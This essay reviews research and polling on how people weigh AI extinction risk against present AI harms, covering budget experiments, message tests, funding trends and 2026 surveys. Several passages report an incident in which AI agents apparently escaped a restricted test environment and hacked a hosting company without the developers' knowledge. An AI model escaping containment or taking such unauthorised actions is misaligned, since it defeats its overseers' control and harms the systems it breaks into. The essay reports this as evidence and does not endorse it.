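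The participants also gave too little weight to the chance of survival, when they should have given more money to the threats humanity was least likely to survive. The researchers fitted a simple formula with separate weights for that chance and for addressability, or how well money works against a threat. The participants' weight for addressability was about 80% of the value that best reproduced the ideal allocations, but their weight for the chance of survival was only about 27% of the corresponding value.

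A second experiment tested two ways of making the problem easier. One group saw the chances of survival instead of the chances of disaster. Another group also saw how many times higher each chance of survival would be if that project got the whole budget, the comparison that gives the answer in the example of 4% and 40%. Neither group did better. The extra figure seems to have confused people, since 59% of those who saw it failed a check of attention and understanding, compared with about a third in the other conditions. Elga and colleagues suggest showing decision-makers complete budgets, each labelled with its estimated reduction in the overall risk of extinction.

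### When the product rule matters

The survival probabilities in these problems ranged from 1% to 99%, so many participants were trying to save a humanity that was almost certainly doomed. In a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter objected that the real chances of surviving each threat are close to 100%, where the product hardly differs from a simple sum. With two threats that have small probabilities r<sub>1</sub> and r<sub>2</sub>, the chance of surviving both is

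(1 − r<sub>1</sub>)(1 − r<sub>2</sub>) = 1 − r<sub>1</sub> − r<sub>2</sub> + r<sub>1</sub>r<sub>2</sub>

If each risk is 1%, their product is only 0.01%, so the overall risk is almost exactly their sum. Elga agreed and worked out how much difference the product makes. Raising s<sub>1</sub> by a small amount x increases the overall chance of survival by x × s<sub>2</sub>, while raising s<sub>2</sub> by x increases it by x × s<sub>1</sub>. The advantage of working on the more dangerous threat is therefore the ratio s<sub>2</sub>/s<sub>1</sub>.

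| Chance of surviving the more dangerous threat | Chance of surviving the other | Extra benefit from working on the more dangerous one |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 40% | 900% |
| 80% | 99% | 24% |
| 90% | 99% | 10% |
| 95% | 99% | 4% |

The second and third rows are Elga's examples. Someone who puts the total risk of extinction this century at 5%, the median estimate among Americans in two of Coleman and colleagues' studies, could ignore the product rule and lose very little. Only someone who thinks AI is quite likely to kill everyone would need it. For that person, the rule strengthens the case for working on AI before other threats, because preventing a pandemic does little good if AI then kills everyone.

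Dividing money too evenly can still be a mistake when the risks are small. In that case, if each dollar spent on a threat has the same effect as the one before, the best plan is to spend the whole budget on the threat that money reduces most. In reality, as Elga and colleagues acknowledge, the first dollars spent on a problem usually achieve more than later ones. That is a good reason for people to spread their money, but the experiment ruled it out.

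All three projects in the task prevented extinction, and none helped people whom AI had already harmed. The product rule doesn't apply to most present harms, because they add up. Protecting one person from fraud does just as much good whether or not someone else loses a job to a biased program. So a participant's poor division of the budget among three catastrophes doesn't show how much of it should have gone to victims of fraud or discrimination.

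## Experiments with messages about AI risk

According to the distraction hypothesis, talk of AI catastrophe leaves less attention and money for present harms. Researchers have tested part of this claim by giving people messages about AI and measuring their concern afterwards. Campaigners have run similar tests to find out which dangers would move people to act.

### The argument from finite attention

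Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues gave a detailed version of the argument in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (Noema, 2023). They point out that governments pass only a certain number of laws each year, academics can study only some of the possible risks, and funders have to choose what to support. Attention is limited too, and people take cues from one another about what deserves it, so public discussion concentrates on a few subjects. If extinction becomes one of those subjects, they argue, regulators and researchers will have less time for privacy, biased decisions and the effects of AI on workers.

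Richards and colleagues add that rules written for superintelligence may work badly for other problems. Limits on the open release of AI models might make a runaway system less likely, but they could also hinder rules that promote transparency or prevent monopolies. Richards and colleagues do not want research on extinction to stop, and they concede that talk of rogue AI draws policymakers' attention to AI safety. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) repeats the complaint about attention, arguing that a focus on humanity's survival can seem neutral but directs attention to imagined catastrophes.

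Even when attention is limited, interest in extinction need not reduce attention to present harms. Suppose a newspaper runs 100 stories a week. Ten are about AI, and eight of those cover present harms. Interest in extinction then raises the number of AI stories to 30, of which 15 cover present harms. Coverage of present harms has nearly doubled, although its share of the AI stories has fallen from 80% to 50%. The additional AI stories replace stories about other subjects, such as sport or housing. Someone who says extinction risk distracts from present harms may mean that present harms get less attention than before, or only that they get a smaller share of the attention paid to AI, and these two claims need different evidence.

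### Headlines about extinction

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments on whether reading about extinction makes people less concerned about present harms. The experiments ran between February and June 2024, with 3,000 Americans in Study 1, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in Study 2, and 4,800 Americans in Study 3. One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short opening text. Other groups read five headlines about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

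Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In Study 1, they rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome. In Study 2, they rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. In Study 3, they rated capability, likelihood and impact. The table shows how the ratings of people who had read about extinction differed from those of the control group.

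| Judgement | Study | Scale | Difference | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
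| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The adjustment accounts for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if all the effects were zero, three or four tests would probably pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

The headlines about extinction made AI seem more capable of causing existential harm, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. In Study 1 they also made AI seem more capable of causing immediate harm, whereas a distraction effect would have made it seem less capable. In Study 3 this second increase was smaller and could be due to chance.

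Only one result suggests that reading about extinction distracts people from immediate harms. In Study 2, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that narrowly missed significance after the adjustment. The drop did not recur in Study 3. The unadjusted p-value there, 0.45, implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as the one in Study 2 is unlikely among Study 3's participants. Half of the people in Study 2 were British and everyone in Study 3 was American, so the effect may differ between the two countries. But chance is at least as good an explanation, given the number of tests.

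Immediate harms remained the greater concern even among people who had just read about extinction. Participants in Study 3 thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them, but they rated the impact of the two similarly. Someone who counted lives would rate the impact of extinction far higher than that of biased software, so the similar ratings could reflect scope insensitivity. The scale could also have produced them, because a person who rates job losses at 8 out of 10 can give extinction only two more points.

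Separate ratings are a weak test of whether present harms lose their share of attention, because participants can raise one rating without lowering the other. In Study 1, perceived capability rose by 0.28 for existential risks and 0.18 for immediate ones, which narrowed the gap by 0.10. In Study 3, it narrowed by 0.13 on the same scale. These differences are small, and Hoes and Gilardi's analysis does not test them. Their results are strong evidence against the idea that a few headlines about extinction make people much less worried about present harms, but they don't rule out a small change in relative priority, or a change that builds up over years of news.

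### Editors, legislators and funders

The researchers chose what their participants read, but outside an experiment editors choose, and they could replace coverage of present harms with coverage of AI catastrophe even if readers' concern about present harms stayed the same.

News coverage of AI focuses more on other risks than on extinction. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) analysed coverage from 27 countries and sorted the risks into six types. Societal risks were the most common, followed by risks to legal rights, cognitive risks, unsafe content, existential risks and environmental risks. Existential risks came fifth in every region except Europe, where they came fourth. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) also found that news outlets emphasised socioeconomic and environmental risks. These studies describe what outlets published, so they cannot show whether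 present harms would have received more coverage without the warnings about extinction. Even if the warnings displaced some of that coverage, present harms still received most of it.

The record of governments is mixed. In October 2023, a few months after hundreds of researchers and executives signed a public statement on extinction risk, President Biden issued an executive order on AI that covered bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement. The AI Safety Summit in the United Kingdom the following month focused on catastrophic dangers. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) argues that global summits naturally take up global threats, as climate summits discuss warming more than habitat loss. It also notes that California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems, and concludes that the evidence largely does not support the distraction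 argument. However, listing laws that passed is a limited answer to Richards and colleagues, because they are concerned about laws that legislators never found time for, which nobody can count.

Funders leave clearer records. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, after the public warnings about extinction, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. Ten foundations, including Ford, later promised $500 million over five years for work on AI's effects on labour, democracy, education and other areas, according to the Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500M to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* (2025). Spending from their shared fund has started slowly, with $8 million for a first group of organisations and $10 million for an open call,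 according to the Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026).

Money for work on catastrophic risk has grown faster. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety, security and the growth of the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. The 2026 figure is ten times the average yearly amount that the ten foundations promised.

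Funding for present harms has therefore grown since the warnings about extinction began, which is evidence against an absolute loss, although its share of funding may still have fallen. A smaller share would be evidence of distraction only if the donors would otherwise have paid for work on present harms. Coefficient Giving also funds work on global health and pandemics, and might have spent its AI money there instead.

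### Which messages people find compelling

Campaigners need to know which concerns will persuade people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to demand stronger rules on AI.

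The poll used maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff, a method that makes people choose between items. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages picked at random, and the respondent chose the most and the least compelling. The simplest way to score a message is to subtract the number of times people chose it as least compelling from the number of times they chose it as most compelling, then divide the result by the number of times they saw it. For example, if people saw a message 1,000 times and chose it 350 times as most compelling and 150 times as least compelling, it would score +0.20. A score of zero means that people chose the message equally often as most and least compelling. Respondents saw each message about 3,500 times in total.

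Messages about jobs had the highest average score. Those about children also did very well, and their scores varied least from one message to another. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. People more often chose messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling, and those about existential risk came last.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that high living costs made job losses feel personal to Americans. They attribute the appeal of messages about children partly to strong emotion and partly to bipartisan concern for children's safety. Focus group participants repeatedly brought up Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, teenagers who died by suicide after conversations with chatbots. Trippenbach and colleagues connect the public reaction to such cases with the availability heuristic, because one widely reported death can make this kind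 of harm seem common.

The ranking mixes present harms with catastrophic risks. The theme of weapons of mass destruction, which could kill millions, ranked above inequality and mental health, which concern harms people already experience. Wording also mattered. One message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality, lowered the mental health theme's average, which would otherwise have been zero. Each theme had only three messages, so a better sentence about extinction might also have changed that theme's rank.

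The paper's abstract calls existential risk the lowest-performing theme across all demographics, but in the detailed results it came last or second to last in most groups, and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

MaxDiff measures only relative appeal, so some message has to come last even if respondents find all 18 persuasive. The test also did not measure whether respondents acted on the messages. Focus group participants cared a lot about jobs but seldom connected the threat to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. A message about jobs could therefore rank first without leading anyone to contact a representative.

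Trippenbach and colleagues recommend talking about jobs and children, but they do not dismiss the risk of extinction. They identify with the AI safety community and hope that everyday harms will prompt rules, such as safety tests before release, that also reduce the risk of catastrophe. They already favoured this strategy before their test, so it would be useful for researchers who are not planning a campaign to repeat the test.

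### Why extinction came last

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for the weak response to messages about extinction: people avoid thoughts of death, underestimate exponential growth and have no personal experience to relate the danger to. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that any of these applies to AI.

**Avoiding thoughts of death.** According to terror management theory, reminders of death cause anxiety, which people control by defending their self-esteem and their worldview. People might therefore dismiss a message that AI will kill everyone.

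Some of the evidence for this theory has failed to replicate. In a 1994 experiment by Jeff Greenberg and colleagues, American students who had written about their own death showed a stronger preference for an author who praised the United States over one who criticised it. *Many Labs 4* (2022), led by Richard Klein, repeated the experiment in many laboratories with more than 1,500 participants and found no such effect, whether or not the original researchers had advised on the procedure. Defenders of the theory replied that the project had departed from its registered plan and that the effect appeared in part of the data. *Mortality Salience Effects Fail to Replicate in Traditional and Novel Measures* (2022), by Bjørn Sætrevik and Hallgeir Sjåstad, also failed to find the expected effects.

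These failures concern how people defend their beliefs after thinking about death. People may still avoid unpleasant messages about dying, for simpler reasons. But Seismic's own ranking fits this explanation poorly, because messages about weapons of mass destruction and messages about children both did better than those about existential risk. Weapons of mass destruction bring death to mind at least as directly as AI takeover does, and the messages about children reminded people of two teenagers' suicides.

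**Underestimating exponential growth.** If an AI system's ability doubles every six months, it will be 64 times as great after three years. Someone who sees the first doubling and expects the same amount to be added every six months will predict that it will be only seven times as great. Trippenbach and colleagues cite experiments in which even highly educated people made this kind of mistake, and they argue that it makes rapid progress towards dangerous AI feel unrealistic.

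The mistake is well established, but it does not easily explain the ranking, because large-scale job losses would also depend on rapid progress, and job losses ranked first. People may also doubt that AI will keep improving exponentially, or that faster progress would lead to extinction. Better arithmetic would not settle those factual disagreements. Researchers could test the explanation by showing some participants a correct projection before the message and seeing whether their concern increased.

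**Lack of personal reference.** People tend to remember information better when they relate it to themselves, which memory researchers call the self-reference effect. Trippenbach and colleagues extend this idea to persuasion. A parent can imagine losing a child but has no experience to draw on when picturing an AI takeover.

Research on other subjects gives some support to this idea. *The As-If Machine* (2026) describes experiments in which people wrote stories with an AI system about how a distant policy risk, such as cuts to science funding, might affect their own lives. The results were consistent with the stories working by making the risk feel closer. But the experiments tested the whole activity and did not separate the effect of the personal details from that of the starting scenario or the shared writing. The stories also had a drawback in one study, where 13% of the responses on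 one theme described focusing on a personal predicament instead of on science funding as a policy.

Personal stakes do not fully explain Seismic's results, either. People aged 65 and over were among the most responsive to messages about jobs, although many of them must have retired. People without children ranked messages about children second. They may have been thinking of relatives, or may have found the harm easy to imagine.

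A simpler explanation is that people think extinction is unlikely. Participants in Hoes and Gilardi's third study rated existential risks as less likely than immediate ones, and people who believe this have reason to find a message about extinction less compelling. Seismic's test cannot show whether this explanation or the psychological ones are right, because its themes differed in many ways at once. An experiment to identify the cause would change one feature at a time, for instance by describing the same loss of control with and without mentioning death.

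### A warning and an incident

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups that the consultancy held in July and August 2026. In a dial test, participants turn a dial as they listen to a message to show how they feel about each part of it. A change in events gave the consultancy an informal comparison.

The July script used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies, as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Before the August groups met, details emerged of how OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a restricted test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the incident. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified.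 According to Engagious, the new script had a sizable persuasive effect, and people no longer dismissed future dangers as implausible fearmongering.

Availability would predict this, since participants now had a case to think of. But the incident was also relevant evidence, because learning that an AI system escaped from a test environment gives people who doubt that one could escape human control good reason to reconsider. It is much weaker evidence that such a system could kill everyone, so going from doubt to near certainty about extinction would be an overreaction. Engagious reports no probability estimates that would show how much participants' views changed.

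The comparison has other weaknesses. Engagious gives no sample size and had no control group. It also changed other parts of the script, replacing a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanizing, and admitting that the risks sounded like science fiction. That admission may be why participants in August mentioned *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and other films.

The most successful script began with jobs, harm to children and privacy, moved on to the Hugging Face incident, and then raised catastrophe. Engagious did not test the same parts in a different order, but if this order helped, talking about present harms can make people more willing to listen to warnings about future ones, rather than compete with those warnings. In July, participants had supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so a campaign for those policies might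 not need to persuade them about extinction.

### Reading and listening for longer

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, used longer texts than a set of five headlines, which takes a minute or two to read. They mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms, for example by saying that a model "thinks", affects public perceptions. Such language made little or no difference among 718 Americans who read neutral explanations of AI with or without it. Another 97 people read a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from published articles on catastrophic risks and major harms to society.

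Hou and colleagues compared answers before and after reading using Bayes factors, which measure how many times more probable the data are if there was a change than if there was none. The factor was about 147,000 for AI's overall effect on society, which people viewed less favourably after reading the Doomsday packet. It was about 37 for confidence in safety testing, which fell. The data favoured little or no change in people's views on whether AI would replace human workers. The results for loss of human control were inconclusive, which is surprising after a packet about catastrophic risk.

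The result for work is consistent with Hoes and Gilardi's finding that messages about catastrophe leave views of other harms mostly unchanged. But Hou and colleagues asked whether AI would match doctors and teachers and whether people would prefer it to them, not how much people worried about losing jobs. The result for safety testing is less certain than its Bayes factor suggests, because the researchers used different questions before and after the reading. If the later questions drew more sceptical answers, confidence would seem to fall even if nobody changed their mind. The result for society is more secure because they used the same question both times.

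Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, studied an audience that spent about an hour on the subject. In March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

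About 180 people attended, and 89 completed matching surveys before and after. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, with 29 people raising their estimates, 6 lowering them, and 54 keeping them the same. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change because people chose from seven ranges and Kestin and Soares used the midpoint of each, so the median could not fall between 50% and 70%.

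People who knew less about the subject beforehand changed their estimates more.

| Prior familiarity | People | Estimate rose | Estimate fell | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

(One other person had heard nothing about the subject.) The groups began with similar estimates, so high starting estimates alone don't explain why the better-informed people's estimates stayed about the same. They had probably heard the arguments before. The fall among experts comes from only two people and could easily be chance. Kestin and Soares asked about prior familiarity only after the event. People whom the talk had just persuaded might have decided in retrospect that they had known little before, which would exaggerate the pattern.

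Without a control group, the surveys cannot separate the effect of the arguments from the effects of social pressure or of answering the same question twice. The surveys were anonymous, which would have reduced the pressure. Forty people answered only the first survey, and if those who found the talk unconvincing were more likely to skip the second, the average rise is too high. Soares was also studying the effect of his own talk.

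Before Soares spoke, 93% of the audience already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of respondents in a 2023 national poll. A general audience might change its mind more, because more people would be new to the subject, or less, because fewer would be willing to take it seriously.

Average confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and people whose probability estimates rose tended to become more confident. Kestin and Soares consider this consistent with people updating their beliefs. But a persuasive talk can make people more confident whether or not its claims are true, so the rise in confidence does not show that their estimates became more accurate.

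### Vividness, numbers and probability

These experiments compared whole messages that differed in many ways. As of 2026, no published experiment appears to have varied only the vividness, the number of deaths or the stated probability in a message about AI catastrophe. Researchers therefore have direct evidence that such messages can change opinions, but only indirect evidence of how much the four tendencies contribute.

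Researchers could run a simple experiment on probability by telling different groups that experts put the chance of AI killing everyone this century at 0.1%, 1% or 10%, and keeping every other word the same. Equal concern in all three groups would suggest probability neglect. If concern rose, but by much less than the hundredfold increase in probability, that would suggest overweighting. For example, with γ at 0.5 and δ at 1 in the weighting function from cumulative prospect theory, the weight would increase only eightfold.

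Other versions could change the death toll from ten thousand to eight billion, or describe one named victim instead of giving a total. Participants could then divide a fixed sum between preventing the catastrophe and helping people whom AI has already harmed. Because the sum is fixed, the experiment would also test for distraction, which separate ratings cannot do.

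## Surveys of the public before and after the AI incidents of 2026

Several American polling organisations were already asking about AI when AI agents broke into a company's computers in July 2026, so their results are a rough test of whether a memorable case changes opinion. Pollsters can't control what people read, as researchers can in an experiment. But they can follow a whole country's opinion through years of news, while an experiment can test only a few messages on a few thousand people.

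### Ratings of AI before ChatGPT

*Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception* (Hussain, Mata and Wulff, 2024) introduced the Basel Risk Norms, which are ratings of 1,004 sources of risk, including AI, nuclear energy and vaccination. For these norms, 1,506 people rated how risky or safe the sources were on a scale from −100 to 100. Another 2,360 people rated them on nine qualities, such as how new, controllable and fatal each risk is, as in the psychometric studies of the 1970s. Data collection ended on 10 October 2022, shortly before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, so the ratings predate most people's experience of chatbots.

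Slovic's map of hazards separates dread risk from unknown risk, but the Basel ratings did not separate them as clearly. Two dimensions accounted for almost 80% of the variance in the nine qualities. The first, which captured dread and fatality, accounted for most of that and correlated at 0.82 with perceived risk. Some qualities that should belong to unknown risk, such as newness, were related to the first dimension at least as closely as to the second. Hussain and colleagues conclude that two dimensions may be too few for such a large set of risks. It would therefore be hard to show with questions like these that people fear AI because it is dreadful rather than because it is new.

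Hussain and colleagues analyse the 1,004 risks together and do not discuss AI's score on each quality. Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, describe AI as typically high in novelty and low in perceived control, which puts it closer to nuclear power than to car travel. *Modelling Socio-Environmental Sensitivities*, a study of energy technologies in the United Kingdom, notes that people fear nuclear accidents more than car accidents, although car accidents kill more people. It attributes the difference partly to drivers' feeling of control and to the smaller scale of a crash. People also see more obvious benefits from driving than from nuclear power. AI may be closer to driving in that respect, because people who use a chatbot every day can see how it benefits them.

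A single rating for AI would mix very different dangers. Each item in the Basel Risk Norms is only one or two words long, so someone who reads "artificial intelligence" may think of a homework chatbot, a hiring program or an army of robots. If people gave AI a high dread score because they pictured the robots, researchers would learn little about how they see the hiring program.

People's associations with a word are closely related to how risky they think the thing is. Hussain and colleagues trained a model on a large collection of free associations, the first words that come to mind when people see a given word. From these associations alone, the model explained 74.9% of the variance in average risk ratings. The nine qualities explained 81.8%, and the two together explained 91.0%. If people who once associated AI with film robots now associate it with a hacked company, its perceived risk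 could change even if their answers about control and fatality stayed the same. The finding is only a correlation across risks, though, and it concerns average ratings.

### People who worry more about everything

Rafe and colleagues looked for groups of people with similar patterns of concern in a Pew Research Center survey from August 2024, in which 5,255 Americans answered nine questions about AI. Six questions measured concern about biased decisions, impersonation, misuse of personal information, inaccurate information, lost human connection and lost jobs. The other three covered excitement, trust and regulation.

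Their method, latent class analysis, assumes that each person belongs to one of several hidden groups and that, within a group, a person's answer to one question is unrelated to the same person's answer to another. The probability of a particular set of nine answers is then

P = Σ<sub>k</sub> π<sub>k</sub> × ρ<sub>1k</sub> × ρ<sub>2k</sub> × … × ρ<sub>9k</sub>

where π<sub>k</sub> is the share of people in group k, and ρ<sub>jk</sub> is the chance that a member of that group gives the observed answer to question j. A computer searches for the shares and chances that best fit everyone's answers. Suppose there are two groups of equal size, and that 60% of one group and 10% of the other are very concerned about each of two harms. Someone who is very concerned about both is 36 times as likely to belong to the first group (0.6² against 0.1²).

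| Group | Share of adults | Typical answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI Ambivalent | 10.6% | Spread across every level of concern; 44% more excited than concerned |
| Moderate Skeptics | 17.5% | "Somewhat concerned" about all six harms |
| Concerned Pragmatists | 42.8% | "Very concerned" about all six harms; 68% distrust AI for important decisions |
| Extreme Alarm | 29.1% | The highest levels of concern |

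The number of groups is partly a matter of judgement. The fit kept improving up to seven groups, the most that Rafe and colleagues tried, but they rejected the five-group model because one group would have contained only 1.5% of the sample.

The Moderate Skeptics and the Concerned Pragmatists differed much more in how worried they were than in which harms worried them. Each group's typical answer was the same for all six questions about harms. The survey had no question about extinction, so its results cannot show whether the most alarmed group would also be the most worried about catastrophe. But the answers give no sign that worrying about one AI harm leaves people less worried about another, which is consistent with Hoes and Gilardi's experiments on headlines.

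People who were more concerned about AI also tended to see speeding, drunk driving and distracted driving as bigger problems in their communities. Rafe and colleagues interpret this through the cultural theory of risk, which holds that people's worldviews shape their response to many hazards. A more mundane explanation is that some people choose the strongest answer to any question. Both explanations suggest that part of a person's stated concern about AI has little to do with AI, and this would apply equally to fears about jobs and extinction.

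*Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) describes a survey of 1,409 American adults by the psychologist Matthew Billet and colleagues. Nearly one in three believed that the world would end in their lifetime. The researchers asked how soon the end would come, whether humans or a divine power would cause it, how much personal control people felt they had, and whether the end would be good or bad. Each participant then read about one of five kinds of global risk, including technological risks such as AI.

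People who thought the end of the world was near considered the risks more severe and were more willing to support extreme measures, such as martial law or spending a huge part of the national budget. People who expected humans to cause the end also saw greater risk, while those who expected a divine power to cause it were less willing to support extreme measures. People who thought the end would be good tolerated more risk but also supported extreme measures more, which Billet and colleagues could not explain. These relationships remained after the researchers controlled for neuroticism, political conservatism and several other traits.

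At most about a fifth of the participants read about technological risks, so the study is weak evidence about AI in particular. But it gives pollsters a reason for caution, because a person who says AI will almost certainly destroy humanity may have expected the world to end soon long before hearing of any AI incident.

### The incidents and the warnings

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped a controlled test and hacked into Hugging Face's systems, at first without either company's knowledge. In early September, a researcher at Anthropic, another leading AI company, publicly resigned because he feared that AI could wipe out humanity. Evan Hubinger, also a scientist at Anthropic, then put the chance of this happening within the next decade above 10%, The Straits Times reported in *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called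 for slower development in an essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk also supported a slowdown, while President Trump dismissed warnings about human extinction, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).

If people judge the danger of AI by the cases they can recall, concern should have risen after July, mainly among those who had heard of the Hugging Face incident. It should have risen most for harm by AI systems acting on their own, since that is what the incident illustrates. But most people in Engagious' August focus groups had not heard of it. If only 30% of adults knew about it and one in ten of those changed their answer to a poll question, the national figure would move by only three percentage points.

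The warnings reached more people. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll covered by The Straits Times, 69% of respondents had followed news that leading AI firms wanted slower development. By September, many Americans may therefore have remembered an executive's warning better than the event behind it.

### Questions that pollsters repeated

Measuring change requires asking the same question more than once, and a few organisations have done so over months or years. The table combines results from Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and the Reuters/Ipsos poll.

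| Organisation | Opinion | Earlier results | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 37% (2021), 38% (2022), 52% (2023), 51% (2024), 50% (2025) | 52% (June 2026) |
| Pew Research Center | AI will lead to fewer US jobs over 20 years | 64% (2024) | 71% (June 2026) |
| Gallup | AI does more harm than good | 40% (2023), 31% (2025) | 39% (2026) |
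| Gallup | AI will reduce US jobs over 10 years | 73% (2025) | 79% (2026) |
| Reuters/Ipsos | AI is having a negative impact on society | 36% (August 2026) | 39% (September 2026) |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives | Little different (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) |

Half the country was already more concerned than excited about AI when Pew finished its interviews on 28 June, before the Hugging Face attack. The largest rise in that share came between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT was new and the public statement on extinction risk appeared. The share barely moved over the next three years.

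The overall figure stayed steady, but the views of younger and older adults changed in opposite directions. Between 2023 and June 2026, the share of people who were more concerned than excited rose from 42% to 55% among those under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64.

Gallup's article does not give the month of its 2026 interviews, so they may have taken place before or after the attack. The share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to 39%, back to about its 2023 level. The rise was largest among adults under 30, from 36% to 47%. Pew Research Center had already found growing concern in the same age group by June, which suggests that at least part of the cause came before July.

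Fear for jobs is probably part of the reason young people became more negative about AI. The share of adults under 30 who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% to 73% in two years in Pew's surveys, and from 62% to 75% in one year in Gallup's. The surveys do not show that this fear caused the negativity, but the two increased together, well before most people could have heard of an AI agent hacking a company.

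Only two of the questions in the table definitely have results from both before and after the July attack or the September warnings. The Quinnipiac University Poll has the longer gap, from March to September, and opinion changed little between its two surveys. However, the question was about people's day-to-day lives, which an attack on a company that hosts AI models mostly does not affect. Someone could become much more afraid of AI escaping human control and still give the same answer.

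The Reuters/Ipsos result rose by three points between August and September, to the highest level since the series began in March. The September poll had 1,277 respondents. If the August poll was about the same size, the 95% margin of error for the difference between the two polls is about 3.8 points, so there may have been no real change. Each poll would need about 4,100 respondents to have an 80% chance of detecting a true three-point rise. A new high could also occur by chance. If Reuters/Ipsos had asked the question once a month and opinion had not changed, the last of the seven results would be the highest one time in seven.

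The question about impact on society is also very broad. The Straits Times mentions neighbours' anger at noisy data centres, and a person who lives next to one can answer "negative" without thinking about rogue agents.

These series are good evidence against a large, sudden change in Americans' general view of AI during 2026, but they tell us little about fear of catastrophe because none of the questions in the table is about extinction or loss of control.

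### Questions about catastrophe in September

Pollsters did ask about catastrophe in September, after the attack and the resignation.

| Poll | Interviews | Adults | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September | 2,064 | 17% think it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity; 20% see a significant risk and 26% a moderate one |
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September | 2,051 | Most worry that AI models will harm people by acting on their own; even more worry that people will use them to harm others |
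| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September | National sample | 38% are very concerned, and 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI could threaten human survival |

According to these results, 63% of Americans see at least a moderate risk and 73% are concerned. The two figures measure different things, since people can be concerned about something they think is unlikely, as a parent can be very concerned about kidnapping while knowing that it is rare. Dread would produce this combination of strong concern and a low estimate, but the ten-point gap could just as easily come from the different wording or the different samples. A pollster would have to ask the same people both questions to find out.

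Nobody knows what probability a respondent means by a "moderate" risk; one person might mean 2% and another 40%. When the Forecasting Research Institute changed the format of its questions, the public's median estimate of extinction from AI fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million, and someone who gave either estimate might choose "moderate" from a list. The Politico question was also about AI *eventually* destroying humanity, as The Express Tribune describes it, so a person who expects no danger for 300 years could still see a significant risk.

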